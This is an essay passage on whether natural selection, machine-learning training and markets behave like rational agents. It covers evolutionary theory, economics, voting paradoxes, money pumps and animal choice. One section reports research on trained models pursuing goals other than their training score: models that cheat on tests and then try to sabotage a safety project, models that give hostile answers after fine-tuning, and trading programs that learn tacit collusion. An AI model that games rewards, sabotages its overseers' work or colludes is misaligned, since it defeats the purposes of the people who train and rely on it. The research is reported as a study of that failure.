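Gardner accepts that the theorem doesn't predict perfect adaptation. He thinks it matters because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximising fitness as its goal. If relatives affect one another, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021) reports that Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. The calculation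 supports Okasha on this point, since we can use it to show that Hawks become more common because they are fitter, without ascribing a goal to any animal.

### Grafen's maximising organisms

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify the comparison between organisms and agents more directly. In his "formal Darwinism" project, he imagines each organism choosing from a set of possible traits to maximise some measure of fitness. He then proves that this imaginary choice corresponds to the mathematics of how genes spread.

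His results show that if every organism already has the best trait available to it, selection isn't expected to change how common any gene is, and no available alternative could spread. They also show the converse, that if both of these conditions hold, every organism has the best trait available to it. The results describe a population that has already settled, so they don't prove that a population will reach that state.

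Grafen extends the results to organisms that affect one another by assuming that the effects add up, so that an action changes fitness by the same amount whatever the other animal does. The Hawk–Dove game violates this assumption, because switching from Dove to Hawk gains 1 against a Dove but loses 1 against a Hawk. The animals in the settled population still do as well as they can given what the others do, but this follows from the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy, not from Grafen's theorems.

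Okasha concludes that mathematics alone can't show that selection produces organisms that maximise their fitness. Biologists have to find out case by case whether the assumptions hold. For the cactus, they would have to check whether plants with a different number of spines would leave more offspring, and whether the cactus could have evolved that number.

### What do trained models pursue?

Computer scientists make the same distinction between a process and its products. A training run scores a program's behaviour and adjusts its parameters, but the trained program may pursue something other than the score. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described this possibility in 2019. They imagined a program that searches for good plans by its own standard, which matched the score during training but might not afterwards.

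In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave a simple example using a video game called CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the program only for reaching the coin, so the score was right, unlike the one chosen for the boat race described earlier. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program usually avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, ran past the coin and went to the end of the level.

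"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same score in every training level, so the score did not favour either one. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

Alex Turner argued more generally in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a reward, the number a training process uses to decide how to change a program, strengthens whatever computations led to it. Those computations need not include any representation of the reward itself. The CoinRun program could learn to run right without "wanting" points, just as a duckling can follow its mother without wanting descendants.

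Aiming at the score directly would often be impractical for a program or an animal. The forum post *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* gives the example of a child who avoids stubbing her toes. If she cared only about having descendants, she would have to work out how each stubbed toe would affect her chances of reproducing decades later. Simply disliking pain is much easier. Natural selection doesn't have to predict those effects, because people who react differently to injury actually leave different numbers of descendants.

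The post also describes evolution as consistently optimising for genetic fitness, which is too strong given the Hawk–Dove game. But its explanation of the child's behaviour requires only that selection tends to keep reactions that have worked.

### Evidence from language models

Experiments published in 2025 found a gap between training and later behaviour in large language models, similar to the one in CoinRun. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, while the original model never did.

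They trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. This copy showed no such hostility. Both copies had learned to produce the same code, so the code alone can't explain why they answered other questions so differently.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems, and then rewarded it for passing such tests. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of cases. Another model, whose training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75–90% lower.

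One team trained its model on insecure code and the other taught its model how to cheat, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary models behave this way. The experiments also don't show that any model had a lasting goal rather than imitating a kind of character. But in each experiment, two models that did much the same thing in training behaved very differently outside it. Someone who knew only what training rewarded could not have predicted which model would be hostile.

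### Where the comparison with evolution fails

In one respect, it makes more sense to say that a training run has an aim than to say that natural selection does. When a program learns from a fixed set of examples, there is a definite score, and small enough adjustments improve it. The aim still comes from the people who chose the score. But if two programs train by playing against each other, each one's results depend on what the other has learned so far, and both can end up with lower scores than they started with, as the Doves did after the Hawks arrived.

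Selection also affects behaviour less directly than training does. It changes genes, which help to build a brain, and the brain then learns from experience. A woman's wish to become a violinist depends partly on concerts and lessons that none of her ancestors had. Training sets the parameters that produce a program's behaviour. CoinRun may therefore be a better guide than human history to what can go wrong in training a language model, although the game is much simpler.

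Developers can also test a model in situations that its training left out and then add those situations to the training, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. Nobody did this for our ancestors. But selection continues as long as organisms reproduce, while most models keep the same parameters once they are in use, so a program that runs past coins will keep doing so until someone retrains it.

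## Whether a market behaves like one rational agent

Two programs that train against each other can both end up with lower scores, so it is hard to say what the training as a whole aims at. Markets raise the same difficulty, since a higher price helps the seller and hurts the buyer. When economists call markets rational, they may mean that each firm or trader acts as if it were maximising something, such as profit, or that the market as a whole chooses as one consistent person would. Neither claim implies the other. Three people with consistent preferences can, by majority vote, choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the total purchases of many shoppers who choose at random can look like those of one sensible shopper.

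### Do surviving firms maximise profit?

Few bakers work out the number of loaves at which one more would cost as much to bake as it brings in, although that is where a textbook bakery makes the most profit. Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay on economic method that economists can assume maximisation anyway:

- Firms choose their prices and methods in different ways, whether by calculation, habit or chance.
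- Firms that happen to come close to maximising their returns prosper and expand.
- Firms that don't come close lose money and eventually close.
- So the firms still in business behave, on the whole, as if they were maximising their returns.

Friedman compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow roughly where they would if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as it could.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) had already compared firms to plants that grow on the sunny side of a building, but it drew a weaker conclusion. A firm survives if it makes any profit, and for that it only has to be better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. Competition can therefore select the best method only from those that firms have tried.

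This weaker claim still supports predictions. Suppose two bakeries each take in £1,000 a day. One has six workers and spends £300 on everything else, while the other has three workers and more machines, and spends £620 on everything else. At a wage of £100 a day, their costs are £900 and £920, so both survive. If the wage rises to £120, their costs become £1,020 and £980, and the bakery with more workers eventually closes. The average bakery then employs fewer people, even if every baker truthfully tells an economist that she didn't change her staff when wages rose. Alchian uses wages in the same way to show that economists can predict the effect of a change without assuming that anyone responds to it. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation now admire his paper.

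Survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the score is tied. Half the pairs stop after two tosses, but about a hundred are still playing ten years later. Someone who saw only those pairs might think the leaders were skilled, although they were only lucky.

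Sidney Winter, an economist who worked on this problem from the 1960s onwards, objected that natural selection needs heredity, and that Friedman gave no reason to expect it in firms. If a bakery has a good year because it happened to bake more rye bread, and then chooses its bread at random again, its profits can't make rye more common. Competition can select only routines, the habits a firm keeps from year to year, and only if profitable firms expand. If the owner of a well-run bakery is happy with one shop, she leaves the rest of the town to her competitors.

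Selection also takes time. If wages and flour prices change faster than bad bakeries close, the survivors will be suited to past conditions. A bakery may also go bankrupt before prices settle, even if it would have had the lowest costs afterward.

Alchian thought that imitation works like heredity, because firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard mark-up. Copying mistakes work like mutations, since a firm that copies badly may stumble on something better. But he doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best method. He compared the firm to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but must go down to reach a higher one. At most, then, competition leaves firms whose observed behaviour matches a profit-maximiser's in conditions that have lasted long enough to drive the others out.

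### Shoppers who choose at random

Economists also assume that shoppers maximise utility, and point out that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that this pattern can occur even if shoppers don't maximise utility. Peck (2004) explains that Becker considered shoppers who choose at random and shoppers who try to keep buying what they bought before.

Suppose each shopper has £100 to spend on coffee and tea, which both cost £5 a packet. The random shoppers are equally likely to buy any amount of coffee they can afford, from 0 to 20 packets, and they spend the rest on tea. On average they buy 10 packets of each. If the price of coffee doubles, nobody can afford more than 10 packets of it, and the average falls to 5.

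Part of this fall happens because the shoppers are poorer. To remove that effect, Becker imagined giving them just enough money to afford their old average purchase at the new prices. Ten packets of coffee at £10 each and ten of tea at £5 each cost £150. With £150, each shopper can buy up to 15 packets of coffee, so the average is 7.5, still below the old average of 10.

The same happens with shoppers who stick to their habits. Someone who used to buy 20 packets of coffee and no tea can now afford only 15, even with the extra money. Someone who bought 20 packets of tea can still buy 20. The price rise forces some people to buy less coffee and nobody to buy more.

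So economists can't tell from a falling demand curve whether shoppers maximise anything. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, use Becker's model to assess the defence of rational choice theory that shoppers behave as if they were rational, and judge it "weak" in several senses. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts a different objection, which Israel Kirzner made when Becker's model was new. Kirzner argued that Becker hadn't removed rationality from the model, because the shoppers still take prices as given, responding sensibly to them on average but not helping to set them.

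### Traders who bid at random

People do set prices in a double auction, where buyers can bid and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. In 1962 Vernon Smith published the results of laboratory auctions like this, in which each trader knew what the good was worth to himself but not to the others. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes a session with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The equilibrium price, at which buyers wanted exactly as many units as sellers would supply, was $2.00. The first trade was at $1.70, but prices moved steadily closer to $2.00 over five rounds.

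Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence Traders*, tested whether such results depend on the traders' intelligence. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the idea came from a course in which his students wrote trading programs and asked him to enter one. Gode and Sunder's program was one line of code. A buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the good is worth to her, and a seller asks a random amount between his cost and $200. The program has no memory and does not learn, but it never offers a trade at a loss.

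Economists compare markets by their efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest possible total. Suppose one buyer values a mug at £10 and another at £6, while one seller has a cost of £2 and another a cost of £8. The total gain is largest, at £8, if the £10 buyer buys from the £2 seller and the other two don't trade. If the £6 buyer buys from the £2 seller instead, and the £10 buyer buys from the £8 seller, the total gain is £4 + £2 = £6, and the efficiency is 75%.

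*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) describes markets of 12 traders that Gode and Sunder ran under five different patterns of supply and demand. Business students and random traders with the no-loss rule both achieved efficiencies close to 99%. Random traders without the rule, who could bid more than the good was worth to them, reached about 90% at best. Gode and Sunder found the first result so surprising that they spent months looking for a bug.

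The mug example helps explain why there wasn't one. If all four traders refuse to trade at a loss and keep trading until no profitable trade is left, efficiency is at least 75%, whatever prices they name. Random bidding usually gives a higher figure, because a trader who bids a random price up to £10 outbids one who bids a random price up to £6 about 70% of the time.

When the wrong buyer wins, the loss also tends to be small. Sunder describes a model with one seller whose cost is zero, one buyer who values the good at £1, and an unlimited number of other traders. Suppose the others are all buyers who value the good at 60p. In so large a crowd, someone always bids almost exactly 60p. One of them gets the good if the £1 buyer bids less than 60p and the seller asks less than 60p, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The £1 buyer gets it if she bids more than 60p and at least as much as the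 seller asks, which has probability 0.32. Otherwise everyone tries again. The expected efficiency is

(0.36 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 1) ÷ (0.36 + 0.32) ≈ 79%

The wrong buyer wins more than half the time, but each such win wastes only 40p of the possible £1. If the crowd valued the good at 10p, a win by a wrong buyer would waste more but would hardly ever happen. According to Sunder, the minimum efficiency in this model is about 80%.

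Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of the auction, rather than the traders, produce the efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no auction has a rule against trading at a loss. The organisers can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but they can't stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because they don't know that value. A buyer who never bids above it is showing some rationality. Gjerstad and Shachat are right, and the poor results of the unconstrained traders show that the no-loss constraint matters. But following it takes very little rationality, and a program can do so without comparing one profitable trade with another.

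The claim about prices holds up less well. Gjerstad and Shachat simulated the random traders again and found that the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. They liken this to a grain market where a contract costs $624 just after opening, $371 ten minutes later and $736 after that. When traders instead learned which offers others were likely to accept and chose the offer with the best expected profit, the standard deviation was 1.74, about the same as for people.

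Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that even the average price among random traders can miss the equilibrium by a predictable amount when supply and demand are asymmetric. For example, if there are more sellers than buyers and every seller has a cost of £2, competition should push the price down to £2. But random sellers never ask for less than £2 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price must be above £2. Cliff and Bruten then gave the traders a simple form of learning, which brought their prices much closer to those of human traders.

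The random model has had some success outside the laboratory. Mousavi and Sunder (2023), in *Study of Organization without Strategy*, report that a version of it explained 96% of the variance in the gap between the best bid and the best ask for 11 stocks on the London Stock Exchange. But the sample is small, and the rules for storing and matching orders could easily affect this gap.

More recent experiments use AI traders. In 2025 Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues had large language models trade an asset of known value, in a set-up where people often bid the price far above that value before it crashes. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's value. But Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that learned by trial and error, and found that these traders could learn to hold back from competing with one another without communicating. The traders' profits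 rose, and prices reflected less of what they knew. Traders that learn better can therefore make the market as a whole work worse.

### Do accurate traders end up with the money?

A market could still come to reflect the truth if money flowed to the traders with the most accurate beliefs, as it did among the Kelly bettors described earlier. But those bettors all staked their whole wealth in every round, while real traders also decide how much to spend and save.

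Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out what happens then in a 2006 paper. They assumed that each trader maximises expected utility over time, that the economy's total income stays within fixed limits, and that the market is "complete", meaning that traders can buy a ticket on every event that could matter to them. In the simplest case, where the true probabilities and the traders' beliefs stay the same, a trader's long-run success depends on

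log(discount factor) − extra log loss

The discount factor measures patience. For example, someone with a discount factor of 0.95 cares 95% as much about next year's spending as about this year's. The extra log loss is how much worse a trader's forecasts score, on average, than the true probabilities would. A trader whose total is lower than another trader's eventually loses nearly everything.

If everyone is equally patient, the most accurate traders win, but a less accurate trader can win by being more patient. Suppose half of all years are wet. Ann knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, so her total is −0.051. Bea thinks 60% of years are wet, which gives her an extra log loss of 0.020, but her discount factor is 0.98. Her total is −0.020 − 0.020 = −0.040, so she ends up with nearly all the money, and prices come to reflect her mistaken belief.

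When markets are incomplete, accurate traders can end up poorer than even inaccurate ones who are no more patient. For example, someone who is too optimistic about the only available investment may save more as a result and become richer than someone who judges it correctly.

### Can a group have one ranking?

Even if every trader had accurate beliefs and consistent preferences, the group might not have consistent preferences. Suppose three sisters own a field and choose a crop by voting on two crops at a time. From best to worst, Ada ranks the crops wheat, barley, oats; Beth ranks them barley, oats, wheat; and Cleo ranks them oats, wheat, barley. Wheat beats barley with the votes of Ada and Cleo, barley beats oats with those of Ada and Beth, and oats beats wheat with those of Beth and Cleo. The majority's preferences are therefore not transitive, even though each sister's are.

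Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't solve this problem in general. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. Arrow's theorem is that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
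- No member's preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

The proof uses only lists of rankings and a rule for combining them, so the limit applies to a program that merges results from three search engines as well as to the sisters. But there are exceptions when the rankings are alike in some way. For example, if the sisters were deciding how many acres to sow, and each liked a number less the further it was from her favourite, majority voting could not produce a cycle.

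A market isn't quite a rule of this kind, because its outcome depends on who owns what as well as on how people rank things, and that outcome is a set of trades rather than a ranking. To find out whether a market behaves like one agent, we have to look at what its members buy.

### The representative agent

Economists often model all the shoppers in a country as one "representative agent", who has everybody's income and makes everybody's purchases. This model can fail even when there are only two shoppers.

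Clare owns ten packets of coffee and Tom owns ten packets of tea. Both can buy and sell at world prices, and tea always costs £1 a packet. Clare wants six packets of tea above all, and spends the rest on coffee. Tom wants five packets of coffee above all, and spends the rest on tea. When the price of coffee rises from £1 to £2, Clare's coffee is worth £20 instead of £10, while Tom's tea is still worth £10.

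| | Coffee at £1 | Coffee at £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clare | 4 coffee, 6 tea | 7 coffee, 6 tea |
| Tom | 5 coffee, 5 tea | 5 coffee, no tea |
| Together | 9 coffee, 11 tea | 12 coffee, 6 tea |

At the lower price, Clare and Tom together have £20 and choose 9 coffee and 11 tea, although 12 coffee and 6 tea would have cost £18. At the higher price, they have £30 and choose 12 coffee and 6 tea, although 9 coffee and 11 tea would have cost £29. Each of them chooses consistently, but no consistent shopper who likes coffee and tea would make their combined purchases, because that shopper would be choosing each bundle over the other when the other was cheaper.

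In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the consistency of individuals' choices places hardly any restrictions on their total demand. Total demand can't jump when prices change slightly, it doesn't change if all prices double, and what people want to buy must be worth as much as what they want to sell. Roughly speaking, any pattern that meets these conditions is the total demand of some group of consistent people, as long as there are at least as many people as goods and no price is too close to zero. Demand for a good may therefore rise with its price, and there may be several sets of equilibrium prices.

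However, the theorem lets the economist invent both the people and their possessions. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that data on individual incomes and prices together can rule out some patterns. If we knew that Clare owned the coffee, we would be less surprised that she bought more of it when it became valuable.

In 1992 Alan Kirman used these results to attack the representative agent, arguing that economists have no good reason to expect a group of maximisers to behave like one maximiser. Even a representative agent that makes the same choices as the group may prefer one of two policies when every person in the group prefers the other. An economist who relied on that agent's preferences to judge people's welfare could then recommend a policy that made all of them worse off.

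William Gorman had found in 1953 that for a representative agent to exist however income is distributed, everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way at any given prices. If they do, moving a pound from Tom to Clare doesn't change what the two buy in total, so only their combined income matters. Clare and Tom fail this condition because she spends her extra pounds on coffee and he spends his on tea.

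Becker's random shoppers meet this condition on average, since each of them spends half of any extra pound on coffee. If Clare and Tom had chosen at random in this way, they would have bought an average of 10 packets of coffee at the lower price and 7.5 at the higher one, as a single consistent shopper might. In this case, they would have looked more like one rational agent than they did when each chose rationally.

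### Are a market's preferences only incomplete?

The rise in the price of coffee made Clare better off and Tom worse off. Their combined purchases look inconsistent, but the two would never have agreed to the price change or to reversing it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* that a market's preferences are therefore incomplete rather than inconsistent. People trade only when both sides agree, so he models a market as a group that makes a change only if some members gain and none lose.

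If the three sisters used this rule and all disliked an empty field, they would plant any of the crops rather than leave the field empty. But they would never replace one crop with another, because one sister would always object. If they inherited two fields, one planted with wheat and the other with barley, they would leave both as they were. Indifference between wheat and barley doesn't explain this, because an indifferent group would switch crops for a bonus of £1.

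A group that follows this rule can't return to an option it has left. Someone gains from the first change and loses from none of the later ones, so if her own ranking is transitive, she prefers where the group ends up to where it started. Of the usual conditions on a ranking, the group's ranking has to give up only completeness.

But real markets don't fully follow this rule. A trade needs the consent of the buyer and the seller, but not of everyone else it affects. If Clare starts selling her coffee at half price, other coffee growers may lose money, but she doesn't need their consent. Wentworth's model fits a town of competing shops less well than it fits a group in which any member can block a change.

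In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell also argued that members of such a group would often have reason to complete its preferences. Suppose one change would give Clare £100 and cost Tom £1, while another would give Tom £100 and cost Clare £1. If each can block any change that costs them money, neither change happens. If they agree in advance to accept both, each ends up £99 better off. With enough agreements like this, the group would rank options by something like a weighted total of its members' interests, and would behave much more like one agent. But Clare and Tom would have to foresee both changes and trust each other to keep the agreement after one of them had collected £100.

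## Whether consistency requirements bind a process that has no preferences

Clare and Tom missed a gain because their group couldn't rank the two changes. Someone with circular preferences can do worse, because she may pay to end up where she started. Philosophers use this to argue that rational preferences must be transitive, and they argue similarly for the other conditions on preference. To apply these arguments to a population of yeast or a trading program, we have to find something that plays the part of preferences and something that counts as a loss.

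### The money pump

Suppose Nora prefers cocoa to tea, coffee to cocoa, and tea to coffee. She has a cup of tea. A trader offers her cocoa for the tea and a penny, then coffee for the cocoa and a penny, and finally tea for the coffee and a penny. She accepts every time, so she ends up with tea again and is 3p poorer. This is a money pump, and it works if:

- Nora makes any swap to something she prefers, even when it costs a penny.
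- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- Someone offers her the right swaps in the right order.
- She would rather keep her money, other things being equal.
- She doesn't see the whole series coming.

An observer can check whether Nora makes the swaps, but a woman who got tired of each drink would make the same ones and might think the variety well worth 3p. To call the result a loss, we have to know that Nora's tastes didn't change and that she cares about the money. The loss also requires a trader, who is part of her surroundings. If Nora could foresee the later swaps, she might refuse the first one, but a system that can't look ahead can't avoid the loss this way.

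A Dutch book is a similar trap for beliefs. Nora thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and no rain also has a probability of 0.6. She will therefore pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She spends £1.20 and gets back £1, whatever the weather.

A yeast population can go through something like Nora's swaps. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes an experiment on cells that carried a "killer" virus, which lets its host poison other yeast and protects the host from the poison. The virus lost the ability to make the poison and later the ability to protect its host. Each new type of yeast replaced the one before it, but the final type did worse than its distant ancestors when the researchers grew them together.

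Here the swaps come from mutations, which don't arise in an order chosen for profit. It is also hard to say what the population lost. Its cells are at a disadvantage only if the ancestors come back, and a population has no standard of its own that makes this bad. Parasites are more like Nora's trader, because selection favours any parasite that can exploit a fixed pattern in its host's behaviour. The host then loses offspring, which biologists count as a loss.

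Other traders can use a money pump to take money from a trading program that swaps three goods in a circle. If the developers train the program to make money and its training includes the whole circle of swaps, training will tend to remove the circle. If the program trades only two of the three goods during training, the circle may survive.

### Foragers that choose in circles

Biologists have found many animals whose choices seem to break the rules of rational choice. In 1999 Hurly and Oseen offered wild hummingbirds three kinds of flower whose nectar varied by different amounts. The birds preferred the less variable kind when offered two at a time, but preferred the one with intermediate variability when offered all three. Under the rule economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option shouldn't reverse a preference between two others. *The behavioural ecology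 of irrational behaviours* (2017) separates economic rationality, which requires consistent choices, from biological rationality, which requires choices that maximise fitness. Inconsistent choices can be biologically rational if they leave more descendants.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argued in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that natural selection can favour inconsistent choices. In their model, an animal chooses between kinds of prey and does best if it gains energy as fast as possible in the long run. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result requires only that the options available now help predict those available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle.

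This can produce a circle. Suppose a gull finds two foods on a beach and will find nothing else before the tide comes in.

| Food | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Mussel | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Fish | 6 | 3 | 12 |

If the gull finds a crab and a mussel, it should eat the crab first. The mussel will still be there after four minutes, but the crab will burrow away while the gull eats the mussel. If it finds a mussel and a fish, it should start with the mussel, because then it can have both. If it finds a crab and a fish, it can have only one, so it should take the fish. The gull therefore chooses crab over mussel, mussel over fish, and fish over crab.

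If all three foods are there, the best plan is to eat the mussel and then the fish, for 16 units. Adding the fish reverses the gull's choice between crab and mussel, so the gull also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

An option the animal doesn't choose can also matter as insurance, as Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*. A bird can try a risky food if a reliable one is nearby, because it can switch after a run of bad luck. Without the reliable food, the same risk might kill it. This explanation depends on the bird's energy reserves, which change as it eats. The 2014 model is more general because it works even if the animal's condition never changes.

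### Do finer descriptions restore consistency?

The economist Herbert Gintis wasn't surprised by the 2014 result. He told Nature News, in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that the choices only seem intransitive because there are more than three options. When offered a crab and a mussel, the gull is choosing between "crab, then mussel", worth 14 units of energy, and "mussel alone", worth 4. If we list its options as plans like these, the gull always takes the one with the most energy, so its ranking isn't circular.

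Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues make a similar point in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. The axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, including a single choice between complete rules for how to behave throughout life. An animal's choice in an experiment is only a small part of such a rule. On this view, a gull that follows the best rule for its beach doesn't violate the axioms, even if its choices in an experiment look inconsistent.

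But if we can always describe the options more finely, no behaviour will ever count as inconsistent. Nora could say that cocoa chosen over tea is a different thing from cocoa turned down for coffee, and her choices would no longer form a circle either. In the 1990s, the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This is hard to judge for people, but for the gull we can tell whether two options differ without looking at its choices, because the presence of a mussel changes how much energy it can get.

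The finer description also yields predictions. Suppose an experimenter removes whichever food the gull doesn't choose. The gull should then take the fish over the mussel, and would if it could tell the difference. But if it has evolved a fixed habit of eating mussels before fish, it will lose 8 units each time. The experimenter could even pump it by swapping its fish for a mussel, the mussel for a crab and the crab for another fish, keeping a bite each time. Fawcett and colleagues think that laboratory animals often make mistakes of this kind because they act as if their current options will still be available later. So the gull's habit matches the best plan on its own beach, but not in every situation that could occur.

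Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist, suggested to Nature News that researchers could train animals on foods that disappear and reappear at different rates. If the explanation is right, the animals' circular choices should depend on those rates. Fawcett and colleagues also expect many biases to be stronger in animals that eat fruit or nectar, which come and go, than in animals that graze on grass.

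### How often do animals really do this?

Some apparent inconsistencies arise because the animal's hunger has changed. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that the value of a food depends on how hungry the animal is. In experiments with starlings, a poor third option changed the birds' choices only when it had also changed how well fed they were. Random variation can also mislead, since an animal that chooses a little differently each time may seem by chance to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered more than 20 studies of people and animals and found no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals.

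Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues found in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017) that male flies' choices ranked females from different inbred lines in a single, consistent order, and that these choices increased the males' number of offspring. The evidence on the worm *C. elegans* is mixed. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worm chooses its food as if it were maximising utility. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* found violations of transitivity in the same species, and traced them to the way one smell changes a single nerve cell's response to another smell. Such a mechanism could produce intransitive choices without benefiting the worm.

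The foraging models show that inconsistent choices can be the best ones, but there is little evidence yet that real animals choose inconsistently for this reason.

### Okasha's other cases

Intransitive choice is one of six cases Samir Okasha discusses in which adaptation and rationality seem to conflict. Wilson's review lists the others as cooperation, fairness, trust, risky choice and choice over time. Fairness and trust are the easiest to reconcile with the axioms. Many people will turn down £1 out of £10 if the person dividing the money keeps the other £9, even though they then get nothing. This is inconsistent only if money is all they care about. The axioms allow someone to care about fairness, and a reputation for refusing bad offers may bring her better ones.

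Choices over time are harder. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were a month away. They expect to reverse their preference as the date approaches, which seems to make them vulnerable to a money pump. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that such a reversal can be sensible for someone who doesn't know how risky it is to wait.

Suppose an animal can have 10 grams of food now or 12 grams tomorrow. Half of all places have no thieves, and in the other half, thieves take any waiting food with a probability of 50% each day. The food has a 75% chance of lasting until tomorrow, so waiting is worth only 9 grams on average, and the animal should take the 10 grams now. If the choice is instead between 10 grams on day 10 and 12 grams on day 11, the food has about a 50% chance of lasting until either day, so the animal should choose the 12 grams.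 If the food is still there on day 10, the place is almost certainly safe, so the animal should keep waiting, and the reversal that the pump relies on never happens.

### Seeds that hedge their bets

In some desert plants, only some seeds sprout each year, and the rest stay dormant in the soil. Suppose a seed that sprouts leaves 3 seeds in a wet year and 0.25 on average in a dry one, while a dormant seed is still one seed next year. If wet and dry years are equally likely, sprouting gives an average of 1.625 seeds, so an agent that wanted as many seeds as possible next year would always sprout.

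Over several years this would be a disaster. One wet year and one dry year multiply a lineage of sprouters by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is a factor of about 0.87 per year. Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, derive the general rule. Each year multiplies the ratio between two types by the ratio of their fitnesses, so in the long run the type with the higher geometric mean takes over. (For two equally likely values, the geometric mean is the square root of their product.)

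If a fraction p of a lineage's seeds sprout each year, it grows by a factor of 3p + (1 − p) in wet years and 0.25p + (1 − p) in dry ones:

growth per year = √[(1 + 2p)(1 − 0.75p)]

Growth is highest, at a factor of about 1.12 a year, when p is 5/12, or about 42%. Over twenty years, half of them wet, 1,000 seeds become about 56 if all of them sprout, stay at 1,000 if none do, and become about 10,000 if 42% do.

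Expected-utility theory never makes an agent strictly prefer to randomise because, as with the faulty thermostat, an average can't be higher than the best of the values that go into it. The plant's behaviour is compatible with this because the lineage benefits from having some seeds sprout and others not in the same year, rather than from randomness itself. If all the seeds shared one coin that came up "sprout" 42% of the time, the lineage would shrink by about 6% per year. It grows only if each seed has a separate coin. A lineage that directly chose what fraction of its seeds sprouted, and whose utility was the logarithm of its growth, would choose 42% and satisfy all the axioms.

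The individual seed doesn't violate them either. What matters for its genes is how many seeds it leaves compared with the rest of the population. If 42% of that population sprout, the average seed leaves 1.83 in a wet year and 0.69 in a dry one. Measured against those averages, a seed can expect

sprouting: ½ × (3 ÷ 1.83) + ½ × (0.25 ÷ 0.69) = 1

dormancy: ½ × (1 ÷ 1.83) + ½ × (1 ÷ 0.69) = 1

A seed that "wanted" the largest expected share of the next generation would be indifferent between sprouting and staying dormant, like an animal choosing between Hawk and Dove in a population that is half Hawks. It could randomise without lowering its expected share, but would have no reason to choose 42% in particular. A lineage that always sprouted would almost certainly die out. Its expected share would still equal that of the others, because a few very lucky runs of wet years keep the average up.

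*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* concludes from a similar model that behaviour can be irrational for the individual without being irrational for the population. This applies to the seeds only if the individual's goal is the number of seeds it leaves. If its goal is its share of the next generation, sprouting and dormancy are equally good.

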